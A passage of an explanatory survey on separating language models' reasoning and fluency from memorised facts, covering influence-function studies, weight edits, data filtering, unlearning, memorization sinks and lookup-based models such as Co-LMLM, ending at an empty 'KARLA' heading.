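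Goedecke likes the idea of a small model but doubts that anyone can separate reasoning from facts. People learn a technique from concrete examples and can apply it more generally only after a lot of practice. He suggests that these examples may be "load-bearing", meaning that a model without them would lose the technique too. He also worries that a small model may not have room for broad concepts, which would be a problem if good reasoning needs them. Research at Anthropic found that a question about dogs activates only a "dog" pattern in a small model, while a large one also has patterns for broader concepts such as "animal" and "pet".

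Karpathy and Goedecke both think that reasoning and knowledge are intertwined. Karpathy attributes this to the training data and thinks better data would separate them. Goedecke suspects that the ability to reason itself depends on knowledge, in which case cleaning the data would remove the examples that made reasoning possible. Researchers can test these views by tracing which documents a model's reasoning depends on, deleting memorised material from a trained model, or replacing real facts with invented ones.

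### Tracing and deleting what a model memorised

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) examines which training documents influence a model's answers. It uses influence functions, which estimate how the probability of an answer would change if a given document had counted for more or less in training. The study took two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and ranked five million training documents by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions were simple mathematics, such as working out (7 − 4) × 7 or finding the slope of a line through two points.

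For factual questions, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7% and zero, although many of the answers to individual steps appeared elsewhere in the sample. The influential documents for reasoning tended to show a method, such as code or a formula for calculating a slope. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question usually influenced the others, whereas the answer to each factual question depended on its own set of documents.

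This suggests that a model can do such mathematics without having stored the particular answers. It doesn't refute Goedecke, because many of the documents that taught the method were worked examples. The study also covered only three simple kinds of problem and a small sample of the training data. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning might depend on rare documents that the sample missed, though they think this unlikely.

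In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model's loss changes when its weights are shifted slightly in different directions. Averaged over many texts, the loss changes a lot in directions that matter for many of them and little in directions that matter only for a few memorised passages. They then removed the directions with little average effect from three layers of a model with 7 billion parameters.

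Before the edit, the model could complete nearly all of a set of memorised training passages word for word, and afterwards it completed 3.4% of them. On tests of logical reasoning, it kept between 95% and 106% of its original score. It kept 93–99% on questions that came with a source text, but only 74–86% on factual questions without one. Arithmetic scores fell the most, to 66–74% of the original. In one problem about sheep in three cities, the edited model wrote the same correct steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

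Logic and reading therefore survived the loss of much memorised text, as Karpathy would expect. Arithmetic did not, though a calculator could make up for that. The edit left most of the model's facts in place, so it does not show how a model with no facts would perform. The model's accuracy on the heads of companies fell by 78%, while its accuracy on common facts, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed. Karpathy would similarly keep common facts and remove less common ones.

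### Reasoning about invented things

If reasoning depends on familiar facts, models should reason worse about people and places that don't exist. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, tested this with the opening sections of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics. They replaced the names, dates and numbers with invented ones but kept the logic intact, so that the injured and the dead, for example, still added up to the total casualties. Nine models then answered the same questions about both versions.

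All nine models did worse on the invented versions, by 1.3 to 5.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, so it made almost 1.8 times as many errors. The losses were largest, typically around 10 points, on questions whose answers changed with the names and that required an inference other than arithmetic or working with dates. When the models got a reasoning question about an invented version wrong, they gave the real-world answer only 1–3% of the time. Familiar facts therefore helped them in some way other than supplying the answer, and Tighidet and colleagues don't know how.

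This somewhat supports Goedecke, but the effect is small, and Gu and colleagues found no such loss when they supplied the relevant pages. Accuracy was also lower when about half of the names and numbers were invented than when all of them were, which favours Karpathy. The mixed versions contradicted what the models had learned about things they could still identify, and this conflict lowered accuracy more than unfamiliarity did.

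Other researchers have used invented material for training. Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*, rewarded models for correct answers to questions about purely fictional facts. The models then did significantly better on real questions that require combining several facts. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) describes models that learned invented algorithms only in Python and could then use them in other programming languages. The examples a model learns from apparently don't have to be true, and the model can apply a method in a different form from the one in which it learned it.

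Models may be able to learn some methods without worked examples. Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, trained models on instructions, such as a program's source code, and found that the models could learn to carry them out, though less reliably than when the instructions were in the input. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) first trained models on abstract data generated by simple rules, which is even further removed from facts. These models then learned ordinary language, code and mathematics faster and better than models without that training.

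All of these models also learned from ordinary text at some stage, so none of them shows that a model could learn to reason with no facts at all. But they make it doubtful that reasoning needs a large store of facts. The model in *HRM-Text* (2026) did well on mathematics tests although it trained on only 40 billion distinct tokens, less than 1% of what Llama 3 received. Only a fraction of its training data was meant to teach knowledge.

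*VibeThinker-3B* (2026) answers part of Goedecke's worry about size. It presents a model with 3 billion parameters that performs about as well as leading models of late 2025, such as Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on hard problems in mathematics and programming. It argues that reasoning with checkable answers fits into few parameters, while knowledge of the wider world and "general-purpose capabilities" need many. Knowing that a phone call can wake someone's sister may well need many too, so a small model could be excellent at mathematics and still give the wrong answer about Auckland.

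## How far training has separated fluency from factual recall

If fluency can exist without factual recall, small models should handle language almost as well as large ones but recall far fewer facts. Collado-Montañez and colleagues looked for this pattern in 23 open models from seven families, ranging from 135 million to 32 billion parameters.

### A comparison of 23 models

They sorted existing tests into three groups. Tests of linguistic competence cover grammar, word senses and sentence meaning. In most tests of external factual knowledge, the model answers questions about a passage it is given. In tests of internal factual knowledge, it has no passage and must answer from its weights.

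For each group, they averaged the scores, which run from 0 to 1, and fitted a straight line to them against the natural logarithm of model size. The slope was 0.029 for linguistic competence and 0.059 for internal factual knowledge, so a model ten times larger scored about 0.07 higher on language and about 0.14 higher on recall. Size explained 81% of the variation in recall but only about half of the variation in language. Collado-Montañez and colleagues think language ability levels off beyond 5 to 7 billion parameters.

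The language score combines three abilities that depend on size in very different ways. The slopes in this table come from separately fitting the same kind of line to each set of published scores.

| Ability | What a test item asks | Score from guessing | Smallest model | Largest model | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Which of two sentences is grammatical? | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.000 |
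| Word senses | Does a word mean the same thing in two sentences? | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.023 |
| Sentence meaning | Does one sentence follow from another? Do two questions ask the same thing? | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.065 |
| Recall of trivia | What is the answer to a quiz question? | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.116 |

Models need fewer parameters to learn grammar than to understand meaning. The smallest model picks the grammatical sentence 79% of the time, and a model with 240 times as many parameters does only four percentage points better. But the smallest model does no better than guessing on sentence meaning, and every model below 3 billion parameters scored between 0.48 and 0.54 on word senses, where guessing gives 0.50.

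The slope for sentence meaning is steeper than the 0.059 for internal factual knowledge. It is lower than the slope for trivia, but a model can get nearly half of the sentence-meaning items right by guessing, which leaves less room for improvement. When scores are rescaled so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1, the slopes for sentence meaning and trivia are both about 0.12. So these results don't show that a small model can understand language as well as a large one. Collado-Montañez and colleagues want their Fundamental Language Model to resolve ambiguity and recognise a paraphrase, but the smallest models lack these skills.

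Factors other than size also affect the scores. Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B are almost the same size, but Qwen scored 0.72 on sentence meaning and Llama scored 0.42. Llama nevertheless answered more trivia questions correctly, 51% against 42%. This suggests that training can favour one ability over the other. Some of the low scores may also reflect difficulty with the test format, since the prompts included no worked examples.

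The tests that supply a passage matter because a model that looks things up has to understand what it finds. On four of the five tests, the average score rises from 0.59 for the smallest model to about 0.85 at 9 billion parameters and then stays roughly level. Scores seem to fall after 9 billion parameters only when the fifth test, MultiRC, is included. The largest model scored 0.14 on MultiRC and the smallest scored 0.56, which is hard to explain as a difference in reading ability.

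The measure of recall has a similar problem, because three quarters of it comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A model can fail such a question because it has memorised a popular myth. One part of the test marks free-form answers by how closely their wording matches reference answers. On that part, the largest model scored 0.12, the smallest 0.26, and another model with 32 billion parameters 0.69. These differences can't reflect how many facts the models know. The trivia questions are a better measure, and on them the link between size and recall is stronger than the published slope suggests.

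*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested recall more directly, with 1,400 factual questions in seven grades of obscurity, on details such as the founding year of a museum or sports club and the specialty of a little-known computer scientist. Across 93 open models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, size accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy. Newer models were not significantly more accurate than older ones of the same size, but Li cites an estimate that general capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. Better training therefore keeps fitting more skill into a given number of weights, but not more facts. This is stronger evidence than the 23-model comparison that a small model can be capable, because skill and recall responded differently to the same improvements in training.

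### How much a small model can hold

Small models store less than large ones, but they can still hold many facts. Allen-Zhu and Li measured this capacity by training models on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. They counted what the models learned in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A date of birth in their data contains about 16 bits, because there are 67,200 possible dates. With gender, birthplace, university, subject and employer included, each biography contains 47.6 bits, not counting the person's name.

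Models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters could store about 2 bits per parameter if each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, usually in different words. With 100 appearances, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. Depth and width made little difference.

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters could hold 2 billion bits, or 250 megabytes. That is enough for the details of about 42 million people at 47.6 bits per person, or 21 million if each fact appeared only 100 times in training. Storing each weight in 8 bits barely reduces the capacity of 2 bits per parameter. Compressing the weights to 4 bits, for example to fit the model on a phone, reduces it to about 0.7 bits per parameter, enough for nearly 15 million people.

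Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on random sequences of tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. At that rate, a billion parameters would hold 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes. But the models in their table of capacities have at most 7 million parameters, and random tokens are not facts that a model can use to answer questions. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter for its own models. The 2-bit figure is the most relevant to a cognitive core because it measures facts stated in ordinary sentences, but none of these figures holds for every model.

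Models use this capacity less efficiently when trained on real text. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful biographies with seven parts junk, models stored 20 times less of the useful information, even though each useful fact appeared 100 times. Putting a marker in front of the useful text, as a web address identifies a Wikipedia page, reduced the loss to a factor of two. This supports Karpathy's complaint that models waste much of their capacity on junk.

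It also means that cleaner training data could make a small model store more facts. Limiting a core to a billion parameters would not be enough to keep facts out of it. Its developers would have to control its training data or remove facts after training.

### Restricted and invented training text

The most direct way to keep facts out of a model is to train it on text that contains few of them. In 2023 Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li published TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by larger models using words a three- or four-year-old would know. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters, trained only on these stories, could write several paragraphs of coherent English, which shows that simple fluency requires little capacity. But these models could write only children's stories, and they had still learned common sense from the stories, such as what people do with a ball.

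The BabyLM challenge, which began the same year, limits training text to 100 million words or fewer, to bring it closer to the amount of language a child encounters. Collado-Montañez and colleagues report that the models came fairly close to Llama 2, which trained on trillions of tokens. The organisers chose the limit to study how efficiently models learn, and their text still contains facts, since it has included articles from the Simple English Wikipedia.

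Historians and hobbyists have trained models only on books and newspapers from before a chosen year. This text contains nothing about later events but a great deal about earlier ones, including whatever the writers of the time got wrong. The resulting models therefore still have factual knowledge, though it is out of date.

Training on invented text does not necessarily avoid this problem, because a model can memorise fiction as easily as fact. A model trained on Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies can recall where millions of invented people went to university. If it repeats these details to a user, it is stating falsehoods.

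The capacity experiments suggest a way around this. The models needed hundreds of repetitions to store a fact efficiently, so the training texts could change invented details from one text to the next. If a character is born in a different city in every story, the model has no stable birthplace to memorise. Facts that the developers want the model to learn, such as that ice melts in the sun, could stay the same. Similarly, Morris and colleagues found that models trained on more real text than they could hold memorised less about individual examples and relied more on general patterns.

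Someone still has to write the training text, which must include requests, explanations and arguments as well as stories. If a large model writes it, facts from that model's own training can end up in the text, since even a story about an invented detective is likely to mention real trains and cities.

### Filtering out one subject

Developers can also start with ordinary web text and delete the documents about a particular subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with text related to biological weapons. They wanted to release models that anyone could download and modify without giving people dangerous knowledge. They measured what the models had learned with questions about related but harmless biology.

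The filter flagged any document that contained two or more of 6,178 technical terms. The stricter version deleted every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main training set. In the milder version, a small language model checked the flagged documents from the final part of training and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

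They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The table compares a model trained on unfiltered data with one trained on data that went through the milder filter.

| Test | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered subject (guessing gives 25%) | 43.6% | 33.9% |
| General knowledge in 57 subjects | 45.7% | 44.7% |
| Physical common sense | 76.6% | 76.7% |
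| Last word of a passage | 51.9% | 54.1% |
| Plausible continuation of an everyday scene | 55.2% | 55.8% |

The filter removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing on questions about the subject and barely changed anything else. The remaining advantage may come partly from clues in the answer options. O'Brien and colleagues had already dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, but some clues may have remained. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives.

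When the researchers trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the missing subject, these models also resisted learning it far better than models that had received safety training after pretraining. Some of that safety training lost its effect after further training on ordinary Wikipedia text, but the filtered models did not learn the subject from the same text, presumably because their weights contained no knowledge of it to recover.

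In another test, the researchers gave the models a summary of a scientific paper and asked about its contents. The filtered models answered well, although they had not been trained on the subject. O'Brien and colleagues treat this as a weakness, because an attacker could use a search engine to supply the missing information. For a cognitive core, it is the desired result, because the model can use facts it reads without having memorized them.

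But this experiment removed a narrow subject with its own vocabulary. The unfiltered parts of the training text also contained plenty of ordinary biology, which must have helped the models understand the summaries. Removing facts in general would be much harder, because no list of words identifies them. A novel may mention that the Seine runs through Paris, and a recipe may mention that risotto comes from Italy. Deleting every document with a fact in it would leave almost nothing to learn language from, so a filter for facts would have to rewrite sentences instead of deleting documents.

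### Removing facts after training

A third approach lets the model learn everything and then tries to make it forget selected material. Researchers call this unlearning, and they want the model to behave as if it had never seen that material. The usual test is *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), which provides profiles of 200 invented authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers train a model on all 200 authors, try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them, and compare the result with a model trained only on the rest. Since the authors don't exist, the model can't have learned about them anywhere else.

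None of the methods that Maini and colleagues tried worked well. A common one, gradient ascent, adjusts the weights to make the unwanted answers less probable, but this also damages other abilities. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) reports that gradient ascent caused a large loss of general usefulness, and that a different training objective avoided most of it. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) presents a method that scored 0.99 out of 1 on forgetting two authors. When other methods were used to make models forget 10 or 20 authors, the models' answers about those authors were mostly nonsense, unlike the answers of a model that had never been trained on them.

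In late 2025, *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* still described TOFU as the standard test. Even its hardest version involves only 400 questions, while a billion-parameter model may hold facts about millions of things.

Unlearning also tends to remove too much and too little at once. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) used two common methods to make a model forget a single Wikipedia article. The model lost its knowledge of similar articles at about the same rate. They also made a model forget the Harry Potter books and then trained it briefly on part of their text. Within ten steps, the forgetting was reversed even for passages outside that part, which suggests the model had kept much of what it seemed to have forgotten.

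The weight edit by Merullo and colleagues at the company Goodfire doesn't need a list of things to forget, which makes it better suited to removing memorised content in general. They compared it with a method that learns from examples of the text to remove. Both were effective on text like those examples. They also tested famous historical quotations, which were not among the examples. The model could still complete 16% of these word for word after the weight edit, compared with 60% after the other method.

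Besides the loss of arithmetic, the edit made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8. But its score on the computer science part of a difficult exam stayed at about 26%. It also retained most of its facts, apparently because a fact that appears in many different sentences is harder to remove this way than a passage that always appears in the same words.

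### Storing facts where developers can switch them off

Facts would be easier to remove from a model if they were stored in a known place, as they are in a database. Ghosal and colleagues tried to make a model's weights store facts this way. In an earlier design from 2025, called memorization sinks, they divided the neurons in part of each layer into a shared backbone, which is always active, and a pool of "sinks", only some of which are active at a time. Memorised content collected in the sinks, but nobody could tell which sinks held which content.

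In the 2026 design, each article's title determined which sinks were active when the model processed it. The model had a billion parameters and was trained on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each layer had 500 backbone neurons and a pool of 8,000 sinks, and each article used 100 of those sinks. On average, two articles therefore shared only about one sink per layer.

Training sorts facts between the backbone and the sinks without anyone labeling them. Suppose a village's founding date appears in only one article. Both the backbone and that article's sinks start to learn it. But every other article also changes the backbone, while each sink is active for only one article in 80, so it changes much less often. The sinks learn the date first. Once the model predicts it correctly, there is no error left to correct, and other articles gradually overwrite the traces in the backbone. A fact that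 appears in many articles stays in the backbone because they keep reinforcing it.

To make the model forget an article, Ghosal and colleagues disabled that article's sinks. They then checked whether the model still gave the right answer a higher probability than plausible wrong ones. It mostly lost facts found only in that article, but kept facts that other articles also contained and some that it could infer from the rest of its knowledge. A model trained from scratch without the articles gave closely matching results.

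One version was trained on the Harry Potter books and general web text. When the sinks for those books were active, the model continued the opening words of the first book with Hogwarts and other names from the series. With those sinks off, it continued the same words with coherent sentences about a city council meeting.

The design seems to do little harm to general performance. On four general tests, the model averaged 56.0%, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary model of the same size. But both models were weak, so a loss of understanding could easily go undetected. On one of the tests, which asks what a pronoun refers to, they scored 53% and 51%, where guessing gives 50%. Ghosal and colleagues have not tried the design on much larger models, or worked out how to keep the facts separate during post-training. Developers also have to decide before training what counts as a source, because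 they can later switch off only what they kept separate.

The number of sinks per article controls how much the model memorises. In a smaller experiment, the model gave right answers barely more probability than wrong ones with 50 sinks per article, and nearly six times as much on average with 250. Switching the sinks off made the model forget roughly equally well in both cases.

Switching off every sink would leave only the backbone, with its grammar and the facts that many articles share. That is close to the core Karpathy describes, but these experiments don't show how well a backbone works by itself. Whenever Ghosal and colleagues switched off one article's sinks, they switched on those of the most similar remaining article, so the model always had some specific knowledge.

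## Models that look facts up instead of storing them

Memorization sinks collect facts in known parts of a network, but the facts are still in the weights. A limited memory language model keeps facts in a separate store and looks them up as it writes. Of the models researchers have built, it is the closest to a fluent model without facts.

### The first version

The idea comes from *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025), a Cornell University paper that divides knowledge into common and specific. Its example is a sentence about Napoleon's birth that gives the date, the town (Ajaccio) and his mother's name (Letizia Bonaparte). The common knowledge is that Napoleon had a mother, who gave birth to him at some time and place. This is true of everyone, so a model can use it in many sentences and should keep it in its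 weights. The date, the town and the mother's name are specific knowledge, which helps with very few sentences and so belongs in a database.

Each entry in the database links an entity and a relation to a value. For example, Napoleon's entry for "birth date" has the value "August 15, 1769". To create the entries, GPT-4o first marked the facts in 1,000 documents. A smaller model learned from these examples to mark the rest of the training text, about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. This produced a database of 54.6 million facts.

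The same process inserted a lookup into the training text before each fact. For example, "Napoleon was born on" is followed by a query containing "Napoleon" and "birth date", then the value from the database, and then the date from the original sentence. The training loss covers everything except the returned value and the marker that closes the lookup. The model therefore learns to write the query and repeat the value it gets back, but training doesn't reward it for producing that value from memory. When the finished model writes a query, software finds the closest entry in the database and inserts its value.

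The largest of these models, with 382 million parameters, scored 31.9 on FActScore, which measures the percentage of individual claims in generated biographies that a reference source supports. A standard model trained on the same text scored 14.0, and Meta's Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, scored 34.0.

The format of the database limits what such a model can look up. It can hold a birth date but not the reason an army retreated. The model also has to word its query closely enough to match the label someone else gave the fact.

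### Co-LMLM, step by step

*CO-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) removed both restrictions. Its store can hold any short stretch of text, and its query is a vector, a list of numbers that the model computes from the text so far.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a large model from Google, marked the facts in 60,000 documents. Its instructions were to mark any detail that someone might plausibly type a search query to find. For each marked span, it also wrote a question that the span answers and a reworded version of the answer. Two small models trained on these examples then processed the rest of the training text, one finding the spans and the other writing the questions and answers.

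One example in the instructions begins "Stefan Gierowski (21 May 1925 – 14 August 2022) was a Polish painter". The question for the first date is "When was Stefan Gierowski born?", and the reworded answer is "May 21, 1925".

**Excluding the answers from the loss.** The training text now contains a lookup before the date:

| Part of the training text | In the next-word loss? | What the model can learn from it |
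|---|---|---|
| Stefan Gierowski ( | Yes | Ordinary prediction of text |
| Marker that opens the lookup | Yes | When to look something up |
| May 21, 1925 | No | How to use a returned answer, but not how to produce it |
| Marker that closes the lookup | No | Nothing, because software adds it |
| 21 May 1925 | Yes | How to restate the answer in the sentence |

If M is the set of positions that hold inserted answers and closing markers, the next-word loss is:

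L_next = −Σ log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), summed over all positions t outside M

This loss still includes the original date, but the answer comes right before it, so the model can predict the date by rewording what it has just read and gains little by memorising it.

**Training the query.** The query f is the model's internal state at the opening marker, after it has read "Stefan Gierowski (". The same model also reads the question "When was Stefan Gierowski born?", and its state at the end of the question gives a second vector, q. Both vectors have length 1, so their product f·q measures their similarity on a scale from −1 to 1. A contrastive loss rewards the model for making f more similar to its own question than to the questions for other facts in the same training batch:

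ℓ(f→q) = log [ exp(f·q / τ) / Σₖ exp(f·qₖ / τ) ]

The sum runs over all the questions in the batch, including the right one, and τ is 0.07. Suppose f has a similarity of 0.8 with its own question and 0.5 with a question about another painter's birth. If these are the only two questions, the fraction inside the logarithm is about 0.99. If the batch contains 100 wrong questions, each with a similarity of 0.5, the fraction falls to 0.42. The model then has to separate the right question from the others more clearly to reduce its loss.

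A second term, ℓ(q→f), works in the other direction and matches each question to the right fact. For a batch of B facts, the contrastive loss averages the two, and the joint loss adds a quarter of it to the next-word loss:

L_contrast = −(1 / 2B) Σ [ ℓ(f→q) + ℓ(q→f) ]

L = L_next + 0.25 × L_contrast

For the sentence about Gierowski, L_next is high if the model doesn't open a lookup after the parenthesis or doesn't restate the date. L_contrast is high if the model's query there resembles questions about other people or about other details of Gierowski's life.

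**Building the store.** After training, the model reads the whole corpus again. At every opening marker, software saves the query vector as a key and the marked span as its value, along with the source document. The questions served only to shape the vectors, so the store does not need them. Two articles that mention Gierowski's birth in different words should have keys close to the same question, and so close to each other. Wikipedia produced about 240 million entries, and a large collection of educational web pages brought the total to 2.2 billion.

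Suppose the model has written "The painter Stefan Gierowski was born on" and then produces the opening marker. Software compares the model's state at that point with the keys. If the closest key has a similarity of at least 0.7, the software inserts that key's value and the closing marker, and the model then writes the date in its own sentence. Otherwise, the model continues from its weights. Computing the query takes about 2 milliseconds. A variant that first wrote out a question in words took about 29 milliseconds and scored lower on all five factual tests.

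### Results with and without the store

Feldman and colleagues compared Co-LMLM with a standard model of the same architecture trained on the same Wikipedia text. They also rebuilt the earlier design with better training data. The table gives the scores, in percent, for models with 360 million parameters.

| Test | Standard model | Earlier design | Co-LMLM | Co-LMLM, store off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
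| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 7.5 | 15.6 | 31.4 | 6.0 |
| PopQA (questions on obscure subjects) | 16.2 | 26.6 | 46.5 | 13.5 |
| SimpleQA Verified (hard factual questions) | 0.3 | 5.6 | 21.2 | 0.7 |
| T-REx (completing factual statements) | 46.3 | 47.4 | 47.4 | 27.4 |
| FActScore (claims in biographies) | 10.0 | 22.9 | 34.2 | 18.7 |

Co-LMLM beats the standard model by a wide margin on four of the five tests, but by only about one point on T-REx. A version also trained on web pages scored 21.7 on SimpleQA Verified, about the same as GPT-4o mini and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5. But that test is meant to measure the facts stored in a model's weights, and Co-LMLM could look facts up in millions of entries. Its score shows how much lookup can help a tiny model, which still stores far fewer facts than either of the other two.

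A FActScore of 34 means that the reference source supports only about one in three claims in the model's biographies. They are much better than the standard model's, but a reader still could not rely on them.

Looking facts up did little or no harm to language understanding. On five multiple-choice tests, mostly of common sense, Co-LMLM averaged 40.6% and the standard model 41.8%. Guessing would score 30.7%, so neither model did well enough for these scores to reveal much harm. The versions trained on web pages are a better comparison because they scored higher, with Co-LMLM at 55.1% and the standard model at 55.0%. These tests don't show whether the design would affect longer chains of reasoning.

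For the last column of the table, Feldman and colleagues blocked lookups, so the model had to answer from its weights. The drop on T-REx is the clearest evidence that training kept facts out of the weights. The standard model, which was trained on the same articles, completed 46.3% of the statements, compared with 27.4% for Co-LMLM without its store. The gap on TriviaQA is small because the standard model had learned few of the answers. When the training data included web pages, the standard model scored 18.6 on TriviaQA and Co-LMLM without its store scored 9.2.

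So Co-LMLM stores fewer facts than a standard model, but it still stores some. Some of its remaining score probably comes from good guesses. For example, one T-REx item reads "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian", and a fluent model can guess that a profession such as "actor" comes next.

The model also learned some facts because they were not marked. Gemini's instructions were to mark facts such as the date of the Battle of Gettysburg, but to skip anything an educated adult would know without looking it up, such as that Paris is the capital of France or that digestion begins in the mouth. Co-LMLM is therefore an attempt at a model with the basic education Karpathy wants, not one with no knowledge of the world.

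The test may also understate what the weights contain. Co-LMLM has learned to open a lookup before most specific facts, so blocking lookups creates a situation that never occurred in training. A stricter test would be to train it briefly on related text and check whether it then produces more facts, as happened when Ghosal and colleagues retrained a model that seemed to have forgotten the Harry Potter books.

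The FActScore result is odd, because Co-LMLM without its store scored 18.7 and the standard model scored 10.0. Co-LMLM probably hadn't memorized more about these people, since it did worse on T-REx. FActScore measures the share of claims that are right, so a model can raise its score by writing vaguer claims, and Co-LMLM may have done so. The effect varies across designs. When Zhao and colleagues switched off the database for four of their models, two scored higher than their standard counterparts and two scored lower.

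### Where the lookups fail

Feldman and colleagues examined the web-trained model's answers to 100 PopQA questions, of which it got 45 wrong. In 32 of these cases, it looked for the answer but got back the wrong text. In 12, it never looked up the detail the question asked for. In the remaining case, the retrieved text contained the right answer, but the model didn't state it.

When asked who directed the film *The Photo*, the model retrieved a cinematographer's name and a description of a photographic magazine, apparently because of the word "photo". When asked who wrote the screenplay for *Mary's Ankle*, it looked up the film's year, genre and director but not its screenwriter. Some questions were ambiguous. For example, at least five books are titled *Rage*, and the model named the author of a different book from the one the question was about.

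These errors suggest that the model's weakness is searching, since it nearly always used a correct answer once it had one. Making it look something up before every answer helped only a little. Across all 1,399 PopQA questions, this corrected 101 wrong answers but made 63 correct ones wrong.

### What the design depends on

Co-LMLM holds little factual knowledge itself, but its training data depend on Gemini, which needs broad knowledge to judge whether an educated adult would already know something. This fits Karpathy's prediction that large models would have to prepare the training data for small ones. Once the data are ready, the small models that mark the facts can process new documents without Gemini, and the finished Co-LMLM can write without Gemini or those models.

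The marking is good but not perfect. Feldman and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 check 790 annotations from 25 Wikipedia articles. It judged that 89% marked a real, non-duplicate fact, and that 76% also had the right span, question and answer. The small models missed only 19 of 723 facts. Some questions revealed information from later in the article, which can lead the model to store facts that the design is supposed to keep out of its weights.

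This approach draws a practical boundary between language and facts. The instructions rely on examples and on what people would search for, so they don't need a general definition of a fact. Different instructions would produce a model with different knowledge.

The experiments are also small. Co-LMLM has at most 360 million parameters, a third of what Karpathy guesses a cognitive core would need, and Feldman and colleagues have not turned it into an assistant. The further training needed to do that would change the model's internal states, which serve as the keys to the store, so the old keys might no longer match. Feldman and colleagues list this as an open problem.

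The model's weights fit in less than a gigabyte, but the keys for the store's 2.2 billion entries take up about 210 gigabytes, even when compressed to 96 bytes each. A phone could run the model but would have to reach the store over a network, which loses some of the privacy that makes a small model attractive.

### Forgetting by deletion

Removing a fact from a store is much easier than removing it from a model's weights. Zhao and colleagues and Feldman and colleagues tried this on TOFU, the unlearning test with 200 invented authors. They put the authors' details into the store, then deleted the entries for ten of them, with no further training. Afterwards, a statistical test could not distinguish the model's answers about those ten from the answers of a model never trained on them, and its other abilities did not suffer. Training a standard model to forget the same authors made it less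 useful. Entries can also be edited, so anyone can correct a wrong date without changing the model.

TOFU makes deletion look easier than it would be in practice, because the researchers know exactly which entries belong to each author. The Wikipedia store has a separate entry for every marked mention of a fact, so removing a real person's address would require finding every mention of it, including those in articles about other people. Deleting entries also doesn't remove anything the model learned by accident during training.

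### Ordinary retrieval and search-native pretraining

Most systems that look facts up use a model trained in the ordinary way and add retrieval afterwards, which leaves the facts in the weights. This can work better than Co-LMLM. When Feldman and colleagues gave the standard model trained on web pages four Wikipedia passages with each question, it scored 42.5 on TriviaQA, compared with 36.9 for Co-LMLM, and 86.4 on T-REx, compared with 54.5. Co-LMLM was better on PopQA and SimpleQA Verified. It also improved on all four tests when given the passages in addition to its own lookups, so the two methods can work together.

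In *Search From the Start* (November 2026), Ponkshe, Je and colleagues presented search-native pretraining, which teaches a model to search while it is still learning language. They inserted queries and search results into ordinary documents and trained models with up to 3.3 billion parameters on these documents. As in Co-LMLM, the loss includes the document's own words but not the inserted results.

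Co-LMLM inserts answers from the document itself, so they nearly always contain the fact that follows. Ponkshe and colleagues inserted results from other web pages, which often don't contain it, so memorising it still helped their models predict the text. Their largest model answered 31% of TriviaQA questions without searching and 75% with a web search. Search-native pretraining therefore adds a source of facts but still leaves many in the weights.

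In one experiment, they trained a model with inserted text that summarised the document itself and always contained the missing fact. Without inserted text, its perplexity on new documents was 10.2, compared with 8.0 for the normal version and 7.6 for a standard model, which suggests that it had memorised less. But when it had to use real search results, it answered 9.7% of factual questions correctly, against 12.2% for the normal version, apparently because its training had prepared it less well for imperfect text.

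Ponkshe and colleagues also compared a search-native model with 400 million parameters to Co-LMLM. When both could search the same kind of text, they did about equally well, averaging 19.8% and 19.1% on eight sets of questions. Co-LMLM was much better on obscure subjects, while the search-native model was better at questions that combine several facts. The search-native model could also switch to a web search engine, which raised its average to 27.7%.

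### KARLA

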